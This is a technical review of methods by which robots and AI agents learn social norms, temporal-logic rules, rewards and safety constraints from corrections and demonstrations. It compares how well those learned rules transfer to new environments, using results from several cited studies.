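Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a red block has an owner, and its only rule forbids throwing away owned blocks. If someone then tells it not to throw the block away, the probability of an owner rises to 1 × 0.3/0.3 = 100%. But if another rule already forbids throwing away red blocks, the prohibition applies whether or not the block has an owner, so the probability stays at 30%.

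A correction can therefore mean that the robot has the wrong rule or the wrong idea of who owns the object. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide which to revise. If more than 10% of the permissions the robot has received conflict with its rules, it revises the rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about ownership.

The simulation used to test the system had 20 blocks, and three people owned five each. Three hidden rules prohibited the robot from throwing away owned blocks, picking up one particular person's blocks, or collecting red blocks. The table gives the percentage of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%.

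| Share of blocks with known permissions | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

If these scores cover all 20 blocks, the 94.5% in the second row means the rules were right at least 89% of the time about blocks nobody had mentioned. But with fewer examples, or when ownership was uncertain, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones.

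In another test, the robot had to clear all 20 blocks and learned only from corrections. It made 6.3 mistakes on average when throwing blocks away, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When collecting blocks, the averages were 6.3 and 8.75.

Tan and colleagues also ran the system on a Baxter, a two-armed robot, and recorded three demonstrations without measuring a success rate. In one, the robot tried to throw away a red object and was told, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It then correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same person and left them alone. Later, a second person told it to throw one of them away. It refused, but obeyed when that person claimed to be the sole owner. The robot couldn't tell true claims from false ones, so anyone could get around a property norm by lying.

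The rules in this study transfer better than the beliefs about who owns what. "Do not throw away what people own" applies in any room, but an ownership predictor that relies on where objects lie on one table must be retrained for the next room. The rules apply only to the robot's own actions and can't refer to time, so the system could not learn the norms of borrowing.

Later work has concentrated on identifying an object's owner. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model each person's role in the household and a record of who has used what. This helps it recognise, for example, that a child is only borrowing a parent's computer. When several owners remain plausible, the robot asks. In a simulated home, it found exactly the right set of owners for 98.8% of objects. *COOL* (2026) also finds that a record of who handled what is essential. A plain language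 model scored 0% on the paper's questions about ownership in a shared office. Both systems learn who owns an object, but the norms about what others may do with it have to come from elsewhere.

### Separating norms from personal wishes

A correction shows a robot that somebody objects to what it did. An observer who only watches other people also has to consider what they want. A diner who carries a tray across a cafeteria to return it may be following a norm or may like tidy tables. Only a norm would also apply to the next diner, but a reward function fitted to one diner would mix the norm with that diner's preferences.

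Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people make this distinction. They showed 200 Americans two short illustrated stories, about returning trays and about littering. In each, somebody breaks a possible norm and a bystander either objects or says nothing. Participants judged how likely the norm was to exist and what each person wanted. Their belief in the norm fell after the violation and rose again if the bystander objected, as it would in Cranefield and colleagues' program.

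Tan and Ong compared these judgements with several Bayesian models. The model in which norms influence both people's wishes and their actions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the participants' answers. A model without wishes did much worse, at 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for littering. The evidence that norms matter separately is less consistent. A model with wishes alone matched the full model for trays, at 0.94, but did worse for littering, at 0.77 against 0.93. Before seeing anyone act, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so the study provides little evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar norm.

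### A newcomer among the apple trees

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, implement the idea of shared constraints in a learning program. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is also an author of the previous two studies.) Their setting is a Markov game, a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. The agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own land and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

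The candidates are 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. A prohibition names an action and an effect that the action must not have, such as moving onto a cell with an apple on somebody else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Each candidate starts with a probability of 5%.

The newcomer assumes that all the other agents already know the norms and mostly follow them. This assumption isn't always true, but it lets the newcomer pool evidence from all the agents without working out what each one believes. To judge a candidate norm, the newcomer uses a planner to calculate how valuable each action would be to another agent if that norm were the only one. It then assumes that the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(value).

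A simplified case with the study's values shows how quickly this works. An agent stands next to an apple on somebody else's land. Eating the apple is worth 1, walking past is worth 0, and breaking a norm carries a penalty of 1. Without a norm, the agent takes the apple with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With the norm, both options are worth 0, so it takes the apple half the time. Seeing an agent walk past therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86, and seeing one take the apple multiplies them by 0.68. If agents walk past ten times, the probability rises from 5% to 96%, which is above the 95% threshold at which the newcomer adopts a norm.

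In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits from reward and punishment needed millions. It gave the farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner an average probability of only 40%. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence that the obligation did not exist.

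It also learned many norms that nobody held. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Longer observation lowered its precision, which had been 47% after 75 steps.

One cause is that the program evaluates each candidate norm as if it were the only one, because the 68 candidates can form 2⁶⁸ possible sets, far too many to compare. If cleaners start work whenever the river is more than 30% dirty, they are also at work when it is more than 35% or 40% dirty. Their behavior counts as evidence for all these versions of the norm, and support for the right one does not reduce support for the others.

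The other cause is that agents can comply with a prohibition by accident. The newcomer learned not to move when the river was more than 55% dirty because it never saw anybody do so, but this was only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The false norm did no harm there, but in a community with a dirtier river, the newcomer would stand still until somebody else cleaned up. Oldenburg and Tan tested the newcomer only in the environment where it had learned.

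One experiment tested whether norms survive as members change. Six agents died in turn, and a newcomer with no knowledge of the norms replaced each one. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations often disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied to a single role. A new cleaner, for example, had only one other cleaner to learn from. In a further experiment, three learners started without any norms but came to agree on some, many of them pointless, such as a rule against moving while facing east. Agents that assume norms exist can therefore create them by copying each other's accidental behavior.

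### Unfamiliar norms in new buildings

In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where the other agents follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, like queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm immediately gets a red X that everybody can see. The model writes down its best guess at the norm. It then has to complete new tasks in layouts it has not seen without breaking the norm, and it can no longer revise what it wrote.

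| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Reinforcement learner (best version) | 12.7% | 2.0% |

Norms stated in words transferred to a new layout with little loss, and most failures occurred because the language models had not found the right norm. The reinforcement learner, which trained on each norm for a million steps, had few successes in the original layout and lost most of them in the new one. This is not a fair comparison of rules and rewards, because the language models had seen a great deal of text about buildings and queues, while the reinforcement learner had no prior knowledge. The reinforcement learner also learned which actions to take, not a reward function that a planner could have used in the new layout.

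The language models learned hardly anything from seeing others comply, which is the evidence that the Bayesian programs rely on most. Their beliefs improved mainly after they had broken the norm themselves, and less when they saw others punished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed norm without any punishment. Since every violation in NormGym draws a red X, one such move refuted the belief, but the model gave it up only after receiving a red X itself. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

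## How many environments it takes to identify a rule or a reward

In CleaningWorld and at the dinner table, programs learned rules that worked in training but were not the demonstrator's. If two rules lead to the same behaviour in one setting, no number of demonstrations there can distinguish them, but a demonstration in a different setting sometimes can. Reward learning has the same problem, and researchers have proved how many settings a reward learner needs and how much those settings must differ.

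### A cheaper path must break the rule

Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* assumes that the demonstrator minimises an objective, such as path length, while obeying an unknown LTL formula. If a path with a lower objective value was available and the demonstrator did not take it, that path must break the formula. The method therefore gets examples of violations without anyone having to spill a drink or hit an obstacle.

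People are not perfectly efficient, so the method allows a demonstration's cost to be up to 1 + δ times the minimum, with δ set by the designer. A path then counts as a violation only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.

The program has to find the formula and also the regions its propositions refer to, such as the area that counts as "at the mug". To find the regions, it uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test of whether small changes could improve a solution that has to respect some constraints. For a point x on the path and a region where g(x) ≤ 0, they require

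∇c(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg(x) = 0,

where c is the cost and λ measures how hard the region's boundary holds the path in place. The path behaves like a taut string. Wherever it bends, a boundary must be holding it, and a boundary that it does not touch has λ = 0. The program looks for boundaries that would account for every bend. If the demonstration is slightly inefficient, it looks for those that come closest.

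In a simple test, a demonstrator took a detour to visit a box on the way to the goal, and the program recovered the box exactly. An earlier program, TeLEx, looks for regions that fit the demonstrations as tightly as possible. It returned different boxes depending on where its search ended, because it did not account for why the demonstrator took the detour.

To find the formula, Chou and colleagues repeat three steps:

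1. Find a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies and every known violation breaks.
2. For each demonstration, search for a path that satisfies this formula at a clearly lower cost.
3. If there is one, add it to the known violations and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

When no formula of the current size is left, the program allows a larger one. "Always true" fails quickly, because it permits the straight line that the demonstrator avoided. "Visit A or B" fails if the demonstrator went out of the way to visit both. Chou and colleagues prove that the program finds the shortest formula under which the demonstrations are optimal, provided that its language contains such a formula and that step 2 always finds a better path when one exists. Their planner for complicated robots is not guaranteed to find such a path, though it worked in their tests.

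### The mug, the coffee machine and the goal

In the main example, a robot must go to a mug, then to a coffee machine and then to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The program is given the location of everything on each floor plan and has to learn only the formula.

From one demonstration, it learned to avoid the obstacles, to visit the mug before the coffee machine, and to eventually reach the coffee machine and the goal. It did not learn to visit the coffee machine before the goal. On that floor plan, the shortest path was the same length with or without this requirement, so the formulas with and without it explained the demonstration equally well, and the program could have returned either.

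Chou and colleagues then added a demonstration from a second floor plan, where the robot doubled back to fetch coffee before going to the goal. The program's first candidate formula allowed the three visits in any order. Under that formula, going to the goal before the coffee machine would have been more efficient, so the program rejected it. The next candidate was the true formula, and the robot used it to plan a correct path on a third floor plan.

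Some invented distances show how the second floor plan helps. Suppose that on the first one, the coffee machine is 2 metres to the left of the mug and the goal is 6 metres to the right. Starting from the mug, fetching coffee first takes 2 + 8 = 10 metres, and going to the goal first takes 6 + 8 = 14. The demonstrator would choose the shorter route with or without a rule. If the coffee machine and the goal change places, fetching coffee first takes 14 metres and the other order takes 10. A rule would explain why a demonstrator still fetches coffee first and walks the extra 4 metres. But the program can infer this only if δ is below 0.4, so that 10 is less than 14/(1 + δ). If demonstrators may waste more effort than that, the extra 4 metres could be carelessness.

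This way of learning avoids the table-setting program's mistake about forks and spoons. If either order takes the same effort, breaking the supposed rule wouldn't save any, so the method doesn't add the rule, however often people follow that order. For the same reason, it would miss a real norm that takes no extra effort to obey.

### Two demonstrations for a robot arm

Chou and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm that serves drinks. The arm must press a button on the faucet, grasp the cup and take it to the customer, keeping the cup upright after grasping it. They used two people's movements, recorded in virtual reality, as demonstrations. They set δ to 0.7, so a path counted as a violation only if its cost was less than 1/1.7, or 59%, of the demonstration's.

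The program needed three rounds of about 30 minutes each. Its first formula let the arm press the button and grasp the cup in either order, and required the cup to be upright only once it reached the customer. This allowed more efficient paths that included tilting the cup on the way and grasping it before filling it. The second formula corrected the tilting, and the third also corrected the order.

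The designers had included two irrelevant propositions, one for a different cup and one for an area where the robot could hand over the cup. Both demonstrations passed through this area, but the formula did not mention it because passing through it took no extra effort. The arm then planned the task from new starting positions in the same kitchen.

In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to inspect three places around a building. This time the program also had to learn the regions and how the demonstrator weighed distance against smooth flight. With one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the places to visit. With two, it found the correct formula, and with four, it also recovered the regions and weights exactly.

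These small numbers depend on how much information the program started with. In all three tests, it had a model of the robot's movements and at least the general form of the cost function.

### What one environment cannot reveal about a reward

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask what a reward learner can infer from unlimited data in one environment if it has a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. They require the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one. Under this standard, no learner that uses a usual model of demonstrators can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics or to a new discount factor. Transfer to new starting positions is automatic because a policy already covers every state.

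One reason is that a demonstrator's choices depend only on the average reward of each action. Suppose someone can cross a floor, with a 10% chance of stepping in a puddle, or take a detour with a reward of -3. This person might hate getting wet, with a reward of -10, or might not mind water but find crossing the floor unpleasant, with a reward of -1 each time. In both cases crossing has an average reward of -1, so the person crosses. In a building where the chance of a puddle is 50%, crossing would have an average reward of -5 for the person who hates getting wet and still -1 for the other. Only the first should now take the detour, but an observer could not have told them apart by their behavior in the first building.

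Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the learner considers only a narrower class of rewards that contains the true one. In the puddle example, a learner that considered only rewards based on getting wet would have no difficulty. Limiting a rule learner to short formulas about a few propositions helps in a similar way, but it can also exclude the true rule.

### Two experts in different winds

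A reward learner can also observe experts pursuing the same goal in more than one environment. The relevant theorems assume that experts choose slightly at random, with better actions more likely. Their behaviour in one environment then determines the reward up to changes known as *potential shaping*. Such a change assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s, then subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average Φ of the states that may come next. Over a whole run, these terms cancel on average except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they do not affect behaviour. But the average Φ depends on the dynamics, so if the dynamics change, the terms already included in the learned reward no longer cancel.

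With two environments, the learner can rule out any change to the reward that would have altered behaviour in either one. Earlier work gave an exact condition under which the only remaining change is adding the same constant to every reward, which never affects behaviour, but it assumed perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition is not enough when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations.

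Their counterexample has two states, and the expert is rewarded for being in one of them. In both training environments, the expert's actions have almost no effect on its next state. The old condition holds as long as they have any effect. But the expert behaves almost the same whatever its reward, so a learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward and still find the expert nearly optimal in both environments. An agent optimizing that reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

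Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle. Each environment narrows the reward down to a flat set of candidates, like a line drawn on a map, and the true reward lies where the lines cross. If they cross at a right angle, a small error in either line moves the crossing only a little. If they are nearly parallel, the same error can move it a long way. The guarantee has the form

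loss in any new environment ≤ constant × (error in training) / sin²(θ/2),

where θ is the angle. At 10 degrees, the bound is about 66 times as large as at 90 degrees.

A reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts have the same reward, their environments differ enough, and both experts are nearly optimal under the learned reward. One expert is enough if the new dynamics are close to the old ones, although some error may remain even with unlimited data.

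The constants in the bound are discouragingly large. With the most common model of random choice, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor is 4¹², or about 17 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may do much better in practice. In a gridworld test, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. When these winds were stronger, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had different effects. The learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert.

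The gridworld learner had to find a separate number for every state and action, whereas the coffee robot's program chose among short formulas about five labelled regions, so these results don't show that rules need two demonstrations and rewards need thousands. The theorems also assume that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can explain the expert's behaviour, so adding environments would not by itself help with the water rule.

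### Choosing where to watch

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes a learner that chooses, from a fixed list of environments, where the expert should demonstrate next. It first uses each environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then picks the one where it would learn the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

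Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that after the first phase, the loss in the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In environments not on the list, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are added, because it comes from parts of the reward that make no difference in any listed environment.

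In one experiment, the learners saw 100 demonstrations from either a list of ten randomly generated environments or only one of them. The table gives their worst loss (multiplied by 100) in 1,000 new environments. The first column covers lists whose environments all differed strongly from each other, and the second covers lists that mixed similar and dissimilar environments.

| Learner | All strongly different | Unevenly different |
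|---|---|---|
| Chooses environments, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Uses each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learns a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copies behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred slightly worse than copied behaviour, which counts against the usual argument for IRL that rewards transfer better. Choosing the environments helped most when they differed from one another by uneven amounts, because the learner gained nothing new from many of them.

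In a test with 100 mazes, the learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that used the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it does not prefer any ordinary cell to another.

### Learned constraints

A third option, between learning a rule and learning a reward, is to take the task's reward as given and infer only what the demonstrator avoids, as a numerical function that marks certain states or actions as forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The expert takes the longer way because there is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator where the agent trains doesn't include the lion. The agent notices that the expert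 gave up reward and concludes that the lower bridge is forbidden. Chou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to paths that would have scored better than the demonstrated one.

Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to estimate whether each action in each state is allowed. Training raises the estimate for what the expert did and lowers it for what an agent pursuing the reward would do instead. It also favours forbidding as little as possible. They report that constraints learned from a simulated ant carried over to agents with other bodies, and that learned constraints can also transfer to agents with other rewards. To transfer between bodies, a constraint must refer to something the bodies share. A ban on going behind a wall applies to anything that has a position, but a limit on the angle of an ant's leg does not. The network takes only the current state and action as input, not earlier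 ones.

A learned constraint and a learned penalty can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior in a new environment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the shortest path earns 10 but passes through a certain state, and a longer path that avoids the state earns 9. The expert takes the longer path. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by giving it a penalty slightly above 1, such as 1.5. In a new environment, the longer path earns only 8. The agent with the constraint still takes it, while the agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, which is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 after the penalty.

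Liu and colleagues conclude only that constraints and penalties generalise differently. The expert gave up 1 unit of reward to avoid the state, but nobody knows whether it would have given up 2. The constraint is right if the state contains a lion, but the penalty may be right if it contains a muddy patch.

Safety is one reason to learn a constraint rather than a penalty. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transferred constraint keeps the agent safe wherever the dangerous situations in the new environment overlap with those in the old one. A transferred penalty doesn't guarantee this, because new rewards or dynamics can outweigh it. Learning the constraint requires more data, because the learner has to work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's. The proven upper limit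 on the number of samples is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies a further obstacle to transfer. A careful demonstrator avoids both failure and every state from which failure is inevitable. The learner cannot separate the two, so it learns to avoid both, but which states make failure inevitable depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so a learner might infer that it must never be within 10 metres of a cliff at that speed. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres, so it could obey the learned constraint and still go over the edge. The rule "never go over the edge" would work for both vehicles, but the learner cannot tell from careful drivers' demonstrations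 which of the two rules is the real one.

Demonstrations of several tasks can make a constraint more precise. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, consider a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A learner that has only seen people make sandwiches might conclude that the plate cupboard is off limits, because nobody opened it. Watching someone clear the table would correct this. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives a method that guarantees safety even when the tasks' rewards are unknown, and proves that IRL cannot do so.

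### The coffee order as a formula and as a penalty

A reward learner could also have learned from the coffee demonstrations if its state recorded which places the robot had visited. It would estimate a penalty for reaching the goal before the coffee machine. With the invented distances above, and a reward that falls by 1 for each metre travelled, the first floor plan is compatible with any penalty, including zero. The second shows that the penalty is at least 4. The formula learner also needs the second floor plan, so writing the norm in logic does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

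The formula learner concludes that coffee always comes first, whereas the reward learner infers only a minimum penalty for going to the goal first. If the reward learner settles on a penalty of 5, it will go to the goal first on any floor plan where that saves more than 5 metres. If the norm has no exceptions, the formula learner is right everywhere after two demonstrations. But if the demonstrator would abandon the order to save 8 metres, the formula learner's rule is wrong, and nothing indicates the error because the learner's candidates did not include "coffee first, unless it is too far".

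A third floor plan, where fetching coffee first adds 10 metres, would help both learners. If the demonstrator still fetched the coffee first, the longer detour would be stronger evidence for the formula, and the minimum penalty would rise to 10. If the demonstrator went to the goal first, the reward learner could place the penalty between 4 and 10, and the formula learner would have to reject its rule.

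## A direct test of learned formulas against learned rewards and costs

The coffee example compares a formula with a penalty only in theory. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) compared learned formulas with learned numerical costs and rewards on simulated robots. Their method, Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning, learns a temporal-logic formula from demonstrations. They trained it on the same demonstrations as three methods that learn costs and two that learn rewards, then measured how often each method broke the demonstrator's rule in new environments.

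### Two programs that take turns

The robot is given its task reward, such as a reward for being near a goal, but not the rule the demonstrators followed. One program generates a candidate formula, and a second trains a policy to maximize reward under that formula. Cho and colleagues took this arrangement from Kim and colleagues, who used it to learn numerical costs.

Suppose the demonstrators always pass through a green area on the way to the goal and never cross a red one. A policy trained without a formula goes straight to the goal. The formula program then searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and this policy's runs violate, and it might find "eventually green". The next policy visits the green area but cuts through the red one, so the next formula has to exclude those runs too. As in Chou and colleagues' method, the evidence is behaviour that would have earned more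 but that the demonstrators did not choose.

If every demonstration satisfies a formula, its score is the share of stored runs it rules out, so a formula that rules out 80 of 100 runs scores 0.8. If any demonstration violates the formula, it scores zero, so a single mistaken demonstration can eliminate the true rule. The program also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the formula's size.

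The formulas use a version of LTL for finite runs, in which each atomic proposition is a threshold on one number in the robot's state, such as "distance to green < 0.08". The program learns both the thresholds and the structure. It starts with simple formulas that apply "next", "eventually" or "always" to one threshold, or join two thresholds with "until" or "release". "p release q" means that q must hold up to and including the moment when p becomes true, or for the whole run if p never does. The program then improves the formulas by genetic programming, as Kasenberg and Scheutz did. A state with ten numbers would give 860 starting formulas, so Cho and colleagues used only some of the numbers.

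The policy program works on the product model, but a formula can be evaluated only at the end of a run, which slows learning. Cho and colleagues therefore include the satisfaction margin in the cost, so that a near miss gets a lower cost than a clear violation. They also spread the cost over time by assigning each step the average cost of the stored runs that contain it. The program then maximises the reward minus a weight times the cost, and it raises the weight while the cost stays above a small limit.

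In this last stage, the formula acts as a penalty, so a policy can still break it if the penalty's weight ends up too low. Unlike a fixed learned penalty, this one has a weight that readjusts automatically in each new environment.

### Four rules and five rivals

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first rule | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Maps 1.5 times larger, with different coloured regions |
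| Navigation, second rule | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | The same |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg in contact with the gripper and the hole during insertion | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90°, compared with at most 10° in training |

The three cost learners came from Kim and colleagues, Anwar and colleagues, and Jang, Song and Park (*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, 2023). All three assign a cost to the current state and action. The two reward learners, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, divide behaviour into phases called options. Hier-AIRL comes from *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022).

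Every learner received the same features related to the true rule. The reward learners also received features related to the task, because they had to learn the goal as well as the rule. Cho and colleagues tested several learned formulas, costs or rewards in four to ten new environments per task. For each one, they trained a policy from scratch in each new environment and recorded 1,000 runs.

### Results in the new environments

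The competing methods violated the true formula in more than 85.9% of their runs on every task, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task. Its violation rate there was modest, but its roller often got stuck at the starting point and earned little reward. Getting stuck there doesn't violate the true formula, which requires the roller to avoid contact until it reaches the starting point and to stay there until it begins to press, but doesn't require it ever to press.

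The formula learner had the lowest violation rate on every task and earned high rewards, but it broke the true rule in 63.3% of the peg runs. Cho and colleagues give two reasons. First, a run counts as a violation even if the peg loses contact for a single step, and the violations were very small on average. Second, the policy program treats the formula as a soft constraint, so in unfamiliar settings it sometimes violated the formula to gain reward.

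To check the formulas separately from the policies, Cho and colleagues took one learned formula per task and looked at 1,000 runs that obeyed it. The table gives the percentage of these runs that broke the true rule and their reward as a share of the reward under the true formula.

| Task | Broke the true rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first rule | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation, second rule | 18.5% | 0.69 |
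| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in a shallow hole | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The average violation rate is 7.8%, so in the peg task the policies seem to have caused more of the violations than the formulas did. If the formula in the table is typical, at least 59% of the original peg runs must have broken the learned formula itself for the total to reach 63.3%. But the formulas in the table are examples from the five or ten that the program learned for each task, and the others may have been worse.

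The separate check measures whether the rule transferred, while the main results measure whether the robot obeyed it. A user would care about obedience, because a formula that the robot breaks in most of its runs offers little protection.

Cho and colleagues also tried the peg task on a real Panda arm, with holes tilted at 90°, 60° and −25°. The arm used a formula learned in simulation and inserted the peg while keeping it in stable contact. Only the formula transferred, so the arm first had to learn a new policy for each hole, which took four hours of training with up to 10,000 steps on the real robot. These were demonstrations with no reported success rate, and the competing methods were not tested on the arm.

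### What the learned ordering rule permits

With the distances left out, the true ordering rule and the learned one are

F(red ∧ F(green ∧ F blue)) and ((F blue) U green) U red.

The true rule requires the robot to reach red, then green, then blue. The learned rule accepts every run that does this. It requires that at each step before the robot reaches red, a visit to green is still to come, and that at each step before that visit, blue is still to come. If the robot starts away from the coloured regions and takes several steps to travel between them, the learned rule requires the same order as the true rule.

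The difference appears because "until" is satisfied immediately if its right-hand side is already true. A robot that starts in a red region therefore satisfies the whole learned formula without ever visiting green or blue. The formula also accepts the order green, red, blue if the robot moves from green to red in a single step, and the order red, blue, green if it moves from blue to green in a single step.

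Cho and colleagues don't say which of these cases produced the 18.5% of violations. Slightly wrong distances are an unlikely cause, since the learned thresholds differ from the true ones by only 0.001, while the reported margins imply that runs breaking the rule missed it by about 0.19 on average.

The formula for the first navigation rule has a similar gap. The true rule bans red at all times, but the learned one puts the ban inside an "until", so it does not apply to a robot that starts in a green region. This was probably rare, as only 1.3% of the runs broke the true rule.

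In the peg task, the learned formula requires the peg to be tilted between 34.7° and 39.4° at some moment. The upper limit is accidental but probably does little harm, because a peg tilted further will usually pass through that range as the gripper straightens it.

Both navigation formulas look close to the true rule, and a quick reader could easily miss the gaps. Siu and colleagues' participants often overlooked loopholes of this kind. But someone who knows the true rule can find the gaps by logic alone. To find similar gaps in a neural network's cost function, one would have to search for states where it gives the wrong value.

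### An uneven comparison

The results show that formulas can transfer to larger maps, new surfaces and steeper holes. The results are weaker evidence that formulas transfer better than learned rewards and costs, because the tasks suited the formula learner in several ways.

All four true rules were temporal formulas in the language that the formula learner searched. The cost learners could not record history, so they could not represent "avoid blue until reaching green". At best, they could learn to avoid blue all the time. Even that would have failed, because "until" also requires the robot to reach green eventually, and a ban on certain states cannot make it go there. A robot that avoided red and blue perfectly but drove straight to its goal without visiting green would count as breaking the rule.

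The rivals also failed in the training environments. On the first navigation rule, the formula learner broke the true rule in up to 32.5% of training runs. Cho and colleagues report that this is 50.4% below the best rival's rate, so that rival must have broken the rule in at least 65% of its training runs. If a learner has not found the rule in training, its results on new maps reveal little about transfer.

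Numerical costs can do well when the rule concerns only the present state. Jang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had earlier tested their cost learner on a robot that must carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°. Their method learns a total reward from demonstrations, assigns as much of it as possible to the task and treats the remainder as a constraint. Across tray-carrying, wall-following and wiping tasks, its success rate in new scenarios was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method. They also demonstrated it on a real arm carrying new objects on a tray. The same method failed, along with others, in the later study, which suggests that the choice of rules mattered a great deal.

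Kim and colleagues' method was at a further disadvantage because it relies on demonstrations of several tasks, and this study provided only one kind of task for each rule.

The formula learner also had the task reward, in training and in the new environments. The reward learners had to infer the goal and the rule together, and Cho and colleagues report that they often missed one or the other. Some of the reward learners' failures may therefore have come from missing only the goal.

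The features also matched the rules closely. In navigation, the robot's state included its distance to the nearest red, green and blue regions, the same quantities used in the true formulas. For the peg, Cho and colleagues added the distances from the peg to the hole and to the gripper's jaw, which also appear in the true rule. All the learners had these features, but only the formula learner used a language built from thresholds on single features. Cho and colleagues did not test less convenient features, such as a camera image alone.

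Hier-AIRL is the closest thing to a competing method with memory. Its learned reward depends on the present and previous options as well as on the state and action, so the same place can have different rewards in different phases of a task. Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that must push a box aside before it can enter a room, and Hier-AIRL did almost as well as the expert. However, they used the training environment and did not test transfer.

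An option is also a less dependable memory than an automaton. The agent chooses its own options, and the method doesn't force it to switch only when it reaches green. In a product model, the memory changes if and only if the event occurs, on any map.

### Rewards that remember

A fairer test would compare the formula learner with a method that learns a history-dependent reward or cost from the same demonstrations and features, with the same task reward. It would include both rules that need memory and rules that don't. Some of the demonstrators should also break their rule when obeying it would mean giving up too much. No published study seems to do all of this, but several do parts of it.

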